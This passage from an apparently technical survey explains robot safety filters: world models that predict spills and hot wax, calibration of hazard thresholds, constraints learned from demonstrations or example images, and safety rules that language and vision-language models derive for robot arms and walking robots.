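This time they used a simpler filter with no learned value function. Before the robot carries out a short sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and a classifier estimates the highest probability of a spill at any point in the sequence. If that probability reaches a threshold, the robot stops moving instead.

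They first switched off the filter, had the robot tilt a full bottle 50 times, and checked the probability of a spill that each model had predicted for the sequence that caused it. The colour-only model had predicted a probability below 20% in more than half of the cases, while the model with touch had done so once.

### Measuring what an image reveals

A designer would like to find such gaps before the robot damages anything. For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

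I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observation X is known. The difference between them, divided by H(Y), is 0 when the observation gives no information about the label and 1 when it determines the label completely.

Suppose that the wax is too hot in 10 of 100 images. It looks melted in 20 images, and is too hot in 8 of those and in 2 of the other 80. The uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot is 0.47 bits before anyone looks at an image and 0.33 bits on average afterwards, so the image removes about 30% of it. However, the most accurate guess is still "safe" every time, because even wax that looks melted is usually safe. That guess is right in 90% of cases, with or without the image. Guesses about a rare hazard can therefore be highly accurate even when the camera provides little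 information about it.

With real images, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Kim and colleagues estimate them by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound on the information.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87% |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.801 | 97% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99% |
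| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 84% |

In the wax task, the two cameras differ by only 10 percentage points in accuracy, even though they provide very different amounts of information. In the rice task, the colour camera scores nearly perfectly because it can see a spill that has already happened, so this test cannot detect a prediction gap.

To find prediction gaps, they run each world model 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings and compare the predicted labels with the real ones. Overall, the two rice models did almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. But when the models disagreed, the one with touch was correct in about 75% of cases, and 39% of the disagreements were spills that the colour-only model missed.

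A low information score is harder to interpret than a high one because the image may lack the information or the encoder may have discarded it. A designer needs a new sensor only in the first case. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common way of training world models can reach its optimum with an encoder that drops every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small disturbance grows on its own. In the paper's construction, the stable part of the system evolves independently of the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part therefore allows perfect predictions, but no controller that relies on its latent states can stabilise the system. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports that well-known world models trained on images estimated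 velocity poorly even for a simulated pendulum.

### Training with a camera that the robot will not have

Robots could detect the hot wax if each one had a thermal camera. Kim and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that uses the thermal camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal images.

This cannot add information to a colour image, and the information score stayed low, at 0.15. But the F1 score for the model's 16-step predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received both kinds of image. With the filter trained on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Apparently the model had learned how lifting changes the temperature, even though it still could not infer how hot the wax was.

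This filter intervenes earlier and less consistently than the one with both cameras. The average brightness when it intervened was 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) for the filter with both cameras. If brightness rises linearly over the thermal camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, these figures correspond to about 67 °C give or take 4, and 71 °C give or take 1.5. A robot that had to keep wax at 70 °C would often take it off the heat too soon. The trials did not measure how early intervention would affect a task, because the robot had no task, and a timer that lifted the pan after a few seconds could also have scored 100%. Kim and colleagues also used the best of several saved versions of each filter.

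*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a simulated finger that pushes objects that look alike but differ in stiffness. It measured how well stiffness could be read from the model's latent state using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score was about zero when the model received touch data as an extra input, and 0.43 when it received only images but had to predict touch. On recordings of a real robot, however, a model that had to predict force from images alone scored −0.21, and force was readable, at 0.88, only when the model both received and predicted it. The remedy may therefore work only where the ordinary camera picks up some trace of the hidden quantity, as when wax begins to melt.

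A quantity that can be read from a model's latent state can also have the wrong effect on the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues could read an object's drag almost perfectly from the latent state of one of their models, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further.

### A threshold low enough for the bottle

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the same world model and recalibrated the filter. They used the 50 recorded spills to limit missed hazards, whereas the block tower's calibration used familiar, successful runs to limit false alarms. For each spill, they noted the highest probability the model had predicted for the action sequence that caused it. They set the threshold so that the filter should accept no more than 12% of spills like these. The threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities, since 0.12 × 51 is just over 6.

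The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had assigned a very low probability to many real spills. Each filter was then tested on 50 attempts to pour from a full bottle and 50 from an empty one.

| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both spill rates are close to the 12% target, so the calibration worked as intended even for the poor model. However, the colour-only filter also stopped 82% of attempts to pour from the empty bottle, when there was nothing to spill. It allowed 7 pours from the full bottle and 9 from the empty one, so it hardly distinguished between them and prevented spills by stopping nearly all pouring.

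### When safe and unsafe share a latent state

A full and an empty opaque bottle look the same to the camera, so they can produce the same latent state. If they do, any filter that relies only on the latent state and the proposed action must treat the two bottles alike. It can either allow both pours, spilling rice from the full bottle, or stop both.

In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent state. They also separate two causes. The first is that two situations produce the same observation, as with the bottle. Every encoder then gives them the same latent state, and only another sensor can help. The second is that the encoder discards a difference between observations that another encoder could keep. This happened in their simulated maze, where the world model's latent state hardly changed when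 the visible block moved.

Mootz and colleagues proved in their October paper that watching for prediction errors does not reveal such a gap. In their physical example, a pole is balanced on a cart, and an encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Two runs produced identical latent states throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. A filter like Cao and Bansal's, which becomes more cautious after wrong predictions, would not react, because every prediction about the pole was correct.

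Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. A small invented example has 100 safe cases and 10 hazards:

| Cell | Safe cases | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 8 |

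A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard has to refuse everything in B and C, because both cells contain hazards. It therefore refuses 60 of the 100 safe cases, an overlap of 60%, and no filter of this kind can refuse fewer.

A designer who tolerates more misses can allow B, which reduces refusals to 30% but lets through 2 of the 10 hazards. A better encoder can reduce refusals without any misses. If it moved the two hazards in B into a new cell with only five safe cases, the overlap would fall to 35%.

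The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is always 100% with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every case. It is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution but is not a fixed property of any of them.

### Three designs in the maze

Mootz and colleagues applied this measure to their three filter designs for the maze, using 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions. The paired scenes in the table differ only in the position of the block.

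| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Pairs that share a cell | Runs that stalled | Runs that hit a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 100% | 61% | 1% |
| Joint training with the world model | 94–96% | 98% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate encoder trained only on labels | 44–46% | 9% | 22% | 6% |

The separate encoder has by far the lowest overlap, and its filter stalled least often. But it hit walls more often than the other two, though much less often than the planner without a filter (37%). With 50 or 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, the separate encoder still has by far the lowest overlap, but the order of the other two changes.

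The working filters use a trained classifier, which can tell cases apart within a cell, and they are allowed to miss about 2% of hazards. They therefore refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, 16% with the separate encoder and about twice that with the other two. When they are allowed to miss only 0.2% of hazards, they refuse 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table. When they are allowed to miss 20%, all three designs refuse about 4%. The choice of encoder matters most when a designer can accept very few misses.

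These numbers also depend on how well each classifier learned. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and the block had all the relevant information, yet at the 2% level it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder.

The maze's world model already included a safeguard from Toso and colleagues, which requires the model to infer the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. This encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can change. The robot cannot move the block, so the safeguard does not encourage the encoder to keep information about it.

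Training can instead target the quantity that safety depends on. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole, and in each pair one encoder also had to make the cart's position easy to read from the latent state. This requirement did not make the predictions more accurate. But they estimated that a useful safety bound was possible for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with it, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders they could assess.

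### Hazards like those collected

A limit on missed hazards is closer to what people expect from a safety guarantee than a limit on false alarms. But it requires labelled failures, and a stricter limit requires more of them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tuned warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping this way in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, and needed only about 1/ε labelled failures for a miss rate of ε. Fifty spills are enough for a limit of 2%, but a limit of one in a thousand takes 999 failures, and collecting them would cause an unacceptable number of burns.

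The limit also applies to each hazard separately, so misses add up over a run. About 17% of the random actions in the maze data were hazardous. If a filter accepts 2% of those, it lets through a hazardous action about once every 300 actions. A run in the maze can last 60 actions, so this would happen about once every five runs of that length.

A warning system built from past failures is also reliable only if new hazards resemble the collected ones. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, tested this with a simulated drone in a room with four pillars. Their system stores the states in which earlier flights became unsafe and raises an alarm when the drone comes near any of them. They collected 25 crashes and set the limit on the miss rate at 5%. When the collection included crashes from both halves of the room,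 the miss rate stayed near 5% even if crashes in one half later became much more common. When it included crashes from only one half, the miss rate rose as crashes in the other half became more frequent. By their theorem, if half of all new crashes are of a kind missing from the collection, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to about 77%.

A filter can change which hazards occur. Feldman and colleagues' drone crashed in 52% of flights without protection. When they forbade it to enter the region around the recorded crashes, it still crashed in 32%, mostly near the corners of the pillars, where the recorded crashes gave no warning. When it kept its original plan until an alarm and then steered towards a recorded safe flight, it crashed in 14%. This works better partly because the drone behaves the same until the alarm, so the recorded crashes remain a fair sample of the ones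 it is heading for.

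## Safe demonstrations and example images: what a learned constraint means

The filters for sweets, towers and wax learned hazards from failures that somebody had to collect and label. People often learn what to avoid without such examples. A friend who makes toast in your kitchen will try not to break the plates, even if you never mention them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce inverse constraint learning, in which a robot uses recordings of a person's safe behaviour to infer what that person was avoiding.

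The method treats it as evidence of a constraint when a person passes up a better option. If a driver goes the long way round a clearing when the straight line would have been quicker, there is probably something in the clearing to avoid. The method therefore needs a reward function for each task, which describes what the driver was trying to achieve, as well as a record of how she drove. It also needs a simulator to try the alternatives.

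### Learning what people avoid

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a constraint that forbids nothing.
2. For each task, train a policy in simulation that collects as much reward as it can without breaking the current constraint. In the first round, it drives straight across the clearing.
3. Train a classifier c that gives high scores to the states these policies visit and low scores to the states the person visited. The clearing now gets a high score, which makes it forbidden.
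4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new constraint.

In step 3, the program chooses the c that maximises

average over tasks k of [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ],

where π_k is the learned policy for task k, π_k^E is the person's policy, and J(π, c) is the total score that c gives to the states along the way.

A single task is rarely enough to learn a constraint from. If the person drove only one route, a constraint that forbids every other route fits the recordings perfectly. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze in ten tasks with different starts and goals. When the classifier learned from one task, it added walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. When it learned from all ten, it approximately recovered the real walls. But even with many tasks, two constraints that differ only in states nobody visits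 fit the recordings equally well.

### Which set the robot learns

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this procedure recovers the unsafe set, the states from which failure is unavoidable. Researchers had commonly assumed that it recovers the failure set, such as the positions of the trees in a forest.

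A driver who never hits a tree also never heads for one too fast to stop or turn, because she would then hit it. Her recordings therefore contain neither crashes nor states in which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues show that the best policies for staying out of the failure set are exactly the best policies for staying out of the unsafe set. A policy that never fails cannot enter the unsafe set, since failure would follow, and a policy that avoids the unsafe set never fails, since that set contains all failures.

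This lemma shows only that safe recordings cannot distinguish the two sets. A theorem then establishes which one the procedure returns. In the first round, the best possible classifier gives each state s the score

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ measures how often each policy visits s. Both policies earn a bonus for behaving randomly. The learner has no constraint yet, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state from which she can still avoid failure, and no others. The score is therefore infinite in the unsafe set and finite everywhere else, so one round is enough to recover the unsafe set exactly.

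The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, a classifier that can represent any function, and an expert who is optimal for a known reward yet explores the whole safe region. Real people do not explore like that. With several tasks, the recordings only have to cover the safe region together, but the robot still learns to treat any safe state they miss as forbidden. Someone who always carries glasses well away from the table's edge teaches the robot that a wide strip along the edge is unsafe. One remedy is to ask for the missing demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that chooses informative start and goal points for demonstrations, which recovered obstacles more accurately than choosing them at random.

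The proof also assumes that failure from the unsafe set is certain. If that set is computed for a worst-case disturbance, such as a gust of wind, failure is certain only if the gust comes. A driver recorded on calm days may therefore pass safely through states in that set.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 while a disturbance pushed it at a speed of up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version of the car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to escape the push, and a sluggish version could reverse at 0.1. For each version, the procedure ran for five rounds and learned from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. Qadri and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true unsafe sets, which they computed on a grid of eight million cells.

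The learned constraints resembled the true unsafe sets and were larger for the sluggish car than for the agile one, although both cars faced the same obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. Adding tasks would have required much more training, because each task needs a new policy in every round. The agile car's unsafe set was almost identical to the obstacle. Researchers had often tested inverse constraint learning on agile systems, which helps explain the earlier assumption.

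### The same edge with weaker brakes

Two robots approach the edge of the same table at 1 m/s. The first can slow down at 2 m/s², like the hand with the glass, and the second at 0.5 m/s². Both fail if d, the distance to the edge, falls below 0. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the deceleration, so it is 0.25 m for the first robot and 1 m for the second. Their unsafe sets are therefore d < v²/4 and d < v², respectively.

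Suppose the demonstrations come from the robot with strong brakes. The learned constraint classifies being 0.6 m from the edge at 1 m/s as safe. From that state, the robot with weak brakes will go over the edge at 0.63 m/s even under full braking. If its safety filter brakes only at the learned boundary, 0.25 m from the edge, the robot will go over at 0.87 m/s. The same can happen to a robot whose own brakes wear out after it gives the demonstrations.

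The robot with weak brakes can still use the learned set if it treats it as a failure set and computes a new unsafe set with its own dynamics. It must then stay out of d < v²/4 until it stops. At its own braking rate this takes 1 m, the same distance as if it had known the true edge. Qadri and colleagues expect some excess caution when a constraint passes from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one. But there is none if the agile robot's unsafe set lies inside the sluggish robot's, as they assume, because the sluggish robot can stay outside its own unsafe set indefinitely, which also keeps it outside the smaller one.

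Transfer in the other direction does make the robot too cautious. Half a metre from the edge, the robot with strong brakes could safely move at 1.41 m/s, but a constraint learned from the robot with weak brakes limits it to 0.71 m/s. Recomputing does not help, because the constraint does not show which forbidden states are dangerous only for the robot with weak brakes.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each of several robots and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For these two robots, the remaining set is d < v²/4. Adding a robot that could stop instantly would reduce this set to the true failure set, d < 0.

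Constraints may still transfer better than learned corrections to the reward. According to *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025), reward corrections are easier to learn but may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment, and transferring the constraint instead can reduce this risk.

### When the learned set is useful

A safety filter for the robot that supplied the demonstrations needs the unsafe set, which is usually hard to compute. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained a control barrier function on those labels. For comparison, they trained a second control barrier function on the true labels.

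| Simulated system | Collisions: learned labels | Collisions: true labels | Goals reached: learned labels | Goals reached: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17% | 1.5% | 77% | 98% |

The learned labels worked well except for the quadrotor, which has six state variables and had only 60 demonstrations. A slower training procedure reduced its collision rate to 9%. The point robot's demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, so its learned constraint also ruled out the empty space farther away.

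Yang and Sibai gave their program the same reference controller that had guided the demonstrations, so the program could compute what the expert would have done without the constraint. Human demonstrations do not include that information.

### Keeping the robot's dynamics out of the rule

A constraint is easier to transfer if it does not depend on how fast a particular robot can stop. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, track points on objects in video and learn separately how those points move. The constraint can take only a few geometric forms, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or a maximum tilt for a cup. The method assumes that people keep their movements small, so if someone goes around an obstacle at a distance of 20 cm, it infers that a constraint kept them that far away.

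Qiu, Zhang and colleagues recorded a person pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. A robot arm then performed each task five times and satisfied the learned constraints in every trial. But a designer had chosen in advance which forms the constraints could take, and none of those forms could express that a pan is too hot.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) represents the constraint with a neural network instead. The method uses a learned model of the dynamics to simulate small variations on each demonstration and keeps those that would have earned more reward. If the expert was optimal, each of these variations must break the constraint somewhere, so it can serve as an example of failure without a real failure. In tests with five simulated walking and running robots, policies trained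 with this constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than with an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe recordings. However, if an expert takes a detour out of habit, the method will treat harmless shortcuts as failures.

### A picture of what to avoid

The user can also show the robot a failure. In the filter for the bag of sweets, a trained classifier fixed what counted as failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) extends that filter by letting the user supply an image of an outcome to avoid, such as chocolates in one part of a table. The filter guards against that outcome without retraining, and the user can change the image when the chocolates belong somewhere else.

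The encoder of the world model turns the image into a latent state z_c. The margin function then measures how little the current latent state z resembles it:

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)).

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. P is a small network called the failure projector, which keeps the features relevant to the failure. In a test with a simulated car, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it.

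Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on pairs of images scored by how close together the cars were or, for a real table, how close together the objects were. An image of chocolates on the table therefore means "no objects here". If a user photographs a chocolate beside her laptop because she is worried about the laptop, the filter will protect that spot on the table even after she moves the laptop.

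Next, the designer has to decide how similar a state must be to the user's image to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration on held-out pairs of images that a user would regard as showing the same failure. If the threshold is 0.7, every state with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the user's image counts as a failure. As with the rice bottle, the calibration limits missed hazards. On the real table, the threshold should recognise at least 90% of new pairs of the same kind. This guarantee covers the similarity measure but not errors in the learned value function.

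The threshold can change after training, because subtracting a constant from every margin subtracts the same constant from every value. In the car test, Agrawal and colleagues defined "the same failure" as positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other. With the resulting thresholds, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

To prepare the filter for many possible constraints, the training program picks two recorded images at random for each imagined run. One is the starting point and the other is the outcome to avoid. Apart from the discounting, the safety equation becomes

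V(z; z_c) = min{ ℓ(z; z_c), max over a of V(f(z, a); z_c) }.

The filter missed fewer unsafe states when the program used a wider variety of images as constraints. It classified 22% of unsafe states as safe with only nine typical images, and 8% with the full variety. The figure for a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle was 4%. Those two filters' fallback policies performed about equally well, keeping the car safe from 92% and 91% of the starting states.

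On the real table, a robot arm swept chocolates with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 trajectories and the projector on 300 labelled trajectories, and used 4,000 labelled images for calibration. They then recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden places and replayed them with the filter on. In less than 2% of the states, the chocolates were closer to the forbidden position than the threshold allowed.

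AnySafe also compares its method with three fixed filters, each trained to protect one region of the table. When an image showed a place between two of these regions, the method identified that place as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did. However, the method has been shown to work only with images like those in the world model's training data.

### What the person has to supply

Inverse constraint learning requires a person to perform several tasks safely and someone to specify the reward for each. The demonstrator doesn't have to name the hazard or even know that she is avoiding it. AnySafe requires only one image at the time of use, but the user has to know what she wants to prevent, and a designer must already have decided which similarities matter. The image specifies a failure set, and the filter uses it and the robot's dynamics to work out the unsafe set. The same image could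 therefore work for a robot with weaker brakes, if that robot's world model and filter had learned from its movements.

Neither method can learn about a hazard that no demonstration, label or image represents. Suppose the cord was free in every demonstration of moving a lamp, and the robot's state does not include the cord. The demonstrations then count as evidence that moving the lamp is safe, even when its cord is caught around a pitcher. With AnySafe, the user would have to think of the pitcher breaking before she could show the robot a picture of a broken one. If the projector had learned only to compare the positions of chocolates, it might not match the pitcher on the floor to the failure in her picture.

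## A cup of water and a wet floor sign: rules inferred by language models

A large language model might identify hazards the user has not thought of, because it has learned from a lot of text about spills, fires and wet floors. Two research groups have built systems that get safety rules from such a model and turn each rule into a region the robot may not enter.

The rules are semantic constraints, which depend on what things are as well as where they are. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot arm that carries things across a table with a laptop on it. The arm should go around the laptop if it is holding a cup of water, but may pass over it with a dry sponge. A filter that checks only for collisions treats the cup and the sponge alike, because the space above the laptop is empty.

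### Questions about pairs of objects

The semantic safety filter first maps the objects on the table, using 50 to 200 images with depth measurements taken from known camera positions. One program divides each image into segments, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, converts each segment into a list of numbers. Segments that look alike and lie in the same place are combined into one object, represented by a cloud of points in space. Each object gets the best-matching label from a fixed list of 200 categories, even if it belongs to none of them.

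The language model, GPT-4o, works from these labels and does not see the table. Each question contains a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the robot's hand and the name of one object on the map. The answers produce three kinds of constraint:

- Place: whether the held object may be above, under or around the other object, and so on through 12 spatial relations.
- Caution: whether the robot should approach the other object more slowly.
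- Tilt: whether the robot may rotate the held object freely.

When a robot holds a cup of water near a laptop, the rules are to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, be cautious near the laptop and limit the cup's rotation. Brunke and colleagues ask the language model about each place several times and take the majority answer. They demonstrated the filter on a table with 17 objects, which requires 204 different questions about places for each held object.

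The questions were tested on a set of more than 50 correct rules. When asked for all the rules at once, the model found 78% of the correct ones (its recall), and 29% of the rules it produced were correct (its precision). Asking one question at a time raised recall to 99% and precision to 60%. At those rates, the model would find 99 out of 100 correct rules and add 66 unnecessary ones.

High recall matters more here than high precision, because a missing rule can lead to a ruined laptop, while an unnecessary one usually just makes the arm take a detour. But 66 unnecessary rules put a lot of space off limits, and in a crowded kitchen they could leave the arm with no way through. Brunke and colleagues also adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so it may do worse in a kitchen they did not have in mind.

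### How "above the laptop" becomes a shape

To enforce the place rule, the program copies the laptop's cloud of points and moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach. It then fits a superquadric around both clouds. A superquadric is an adjustable shape that can be anything from an ellipsoid to a box with slightly rounded edges. Its formula gives each position of the robot's hand a number

g = ( (|x|/a₁)^(2/ε₂) + (|y|/a₂)^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + (|z|/a₃)^(2/ε₁),

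where x, y and z are measured from the centre of the shape, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are half its width, depth and height, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how box-like it is. The number is below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. The barrier function is h = g − 1.

For example, setting both ε to 0.2 for a laptop 30 cm wide and 20 cm deep makes the shape nearly a box. If a hand is level with the shape's centre and directly to one side of it, g is (|x|/0.15)¹⁰. At 12 cm from the centre, g is 0.11 and h is −0.89, so the hand is in the forbidden region. At 18 cm, g is 6.2 and h is 5.2, so the hand is outside it. A real open laptop has a less regular outline, and the program fits separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen.

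The filter then finds the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy the barrier condition for every shape. The same calculation, which runs 45 times a second, also accounts for collisions with objects, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits.

The caution rule lowers the limit on how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues let h fall by up to h² per second without caution and h²/4 with caution. At h = 0.4, these limits are 0.16 and 0.04 per second, so a cautious arm can approach at most a quarter as fast.

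The tilt rule is weaker than the other two. A strict limit on rotation might conflict with the other conditions and leave no permitted motion, so the filter only adds a penalty for rotating the cup. The penalty does not guarantee that the cup stays upright, but in a comparison, the hand's median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

### Forty trajectories without a violation

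Brunke and colleagues had a person steer a real robot arm by remote control through eight combinations of scene and held object. For each kind of filter, they recorded five trajectories per combination, or 40 in all. The table gives the average share of time the arm spent violating at least one semantic or geometric constraint.

| On the table | In the hand | No filter | Geometric filter |
|---|---|---|---|
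| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% |

The arm was in violation an average of 46% of the time across all eight rows with no filter, and 30% with the geometric filter. With the semantic filter, the figure was 0% in every row.

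The violation counts cover only constraints that the system itself generated. If the language model had left out the rule about the laptop, the arm could have carried water over the laptop and the score would still have been zero. Unnecessary rules raise the counts in the other columns, because the geometric filter gets a violation whenever the arm enters a space that only a mistaken rule protects. Brunke and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, saying that the filter accounts for "any semantic constraints generated by our synthesis module". The 40 trajectories show that the arm stays out of the shapes, but the evidence that the shapes are the right ones comes from the separate test with 50-odd constraints.

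They also tested the filter in a real kitchen, on policies trained for five transport tasks. It stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people moved bottles by remote control slightly faster with the filter (132 an hour) than without it (120), and the share of time spent in violation fell from 5% to zero.

### Rules for a corridor the robot has not seen

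The semantic safety filter needs a map before the arm moves, and it assumes that only the arm moves objects. A robot walking through a hospital has to work out the rules as it goes. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does this without being given a map or a list of local rules. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, derives the rules from the robot's camera images.

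The model is a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Its fixed instructions describe general categories, such as objects that imply danger nearby, without naming any particular object. For each image, the model writes a short justification, lists the relevant things in view and then produces two lists of predicates, one for safe regions and one for unsafe ones. A predicate combines a thing with one of four spatial terms:

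- ON(floor) is the surface of the floor. The term applies to surfaces that people intend for travel, and also to surfaces the robot should avoid.
- NEAR(table) is the table itself, as something to collide with.
- AROUND(wet floor sign) is the area surrounding the sign.
- BETWEEN(cones) is the space that a row of cones closes off.

The right predicates depend on the situation. In one of CORE's tests, the robot must not leave the pavement to cut across grass. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), a legged robot came to a road-work sign that told people not to walk on the path. Its model marked the gravel path as high risk and the grass as the preferred route, so the robot went around on the grass. A version that used only geometry walked into the construction site.

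Next, CORE finds these regions in the image, a step called grounding. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each object. For AROUND, the program widens the marked area. For BETWEEN, it draws the tightest outline without dents around all the cones. It then combines the safe regions and removes the unsafe ones, so any area that no predicate covers counts as unsafe.

The program widens a patch by about 25 pixels on each side, so the buffer's width in metres grows with distance from the camera. With the real robot's camera, the buffer is roughly 14 cm wide on each side for a sign 3 m away and 32 cm for one 7 m away. Neither width depends on the size of the wet area.

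### Twelve sightings against three

Depth measurements place the pixels on a floor map with cells 20 cm wide. Each point that lands in a cell counts as one safe or one unsafe sighting, and CORE estimates the probability that the cell is safe as

safe sightings / (safe sightings + unsafe sightings).

With 12 safe sightings and 3 unsafe ones, the estimate is 12/15 = 0.8. The threshold is 0.5, so the robot may enter.

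Those 15 sightings could have come from five images with three points each. The floor may be dry and the model wrong about one image, or the floor may be wet and the model may have missed the sign in four images and recognised it in the fifth. The estimate is 0.8 in both cases. It measures how often the model's answers agreed, and equals the probability of safety only if those answers are usually right and their errors are not all of the same kind. If the floor is wet, it would take ten more unsafe sightings before CORE closed the cell to the robot.

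The barrier function is the signed distance to the edge of the safe area. The robot may approach the edge at no more than a quarter of that distance per second, so its limit is 0.25 m/s when the edge is 1 m away. CORE models the robot as able to stop instantly, so standing still is always permitted. Ravichandran and colleagues note that fast vehicles would need a more detailed model of motion.

### Seeing the danger in time

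A barrier keeps a robot inside a fixed region, but CORE redraws its region as new images arrive. If a new image shows that the robot is already standing on a wet floor, the robot has broken the rule and no filter can undo that. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that an update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe, which means the system has to recognise every danger before the robot enters it.

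CORE discards depth points more than 7 m away, where the measurements are poor, and points less than 3 m away, because nearby objects block the view and worsen predictions. The language model takes 4.4 seconds on average to process an image, and the robot walks about 1.5 m in that time at its top speed of 0.35 m/s. At that speed, the model can process only two or three images while a sign straight ahead is between 7 m and 3 m away.

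The probabilistic guarantee concerns the chance that all the answers miss the danger. Let r be the distance in metres to the nearest unsafe region that CORE has not detected. The proof uses the quantity 1/(r + 0.1), which is 0.24 when the region is 4 m away and 10 when the robot enters it. Under Ville's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative and whose expected value never rises has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. If the robot moves slowly enough, relative to how often it looks, to keep the expected value at 1 or below, the chance that it ever enters an undetected unsafe region is at most 10%.

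Some situations may be so confusing that repeated looks do not help. The theorem gives them their own share of the risk:

P(the robot ever enters an unsafe region) ≤ δ_miss + δ_context,

where δ_miss covers bad luck in ordinary situations and δ_context is the share of situations in which the assumed detection rate does not hold.

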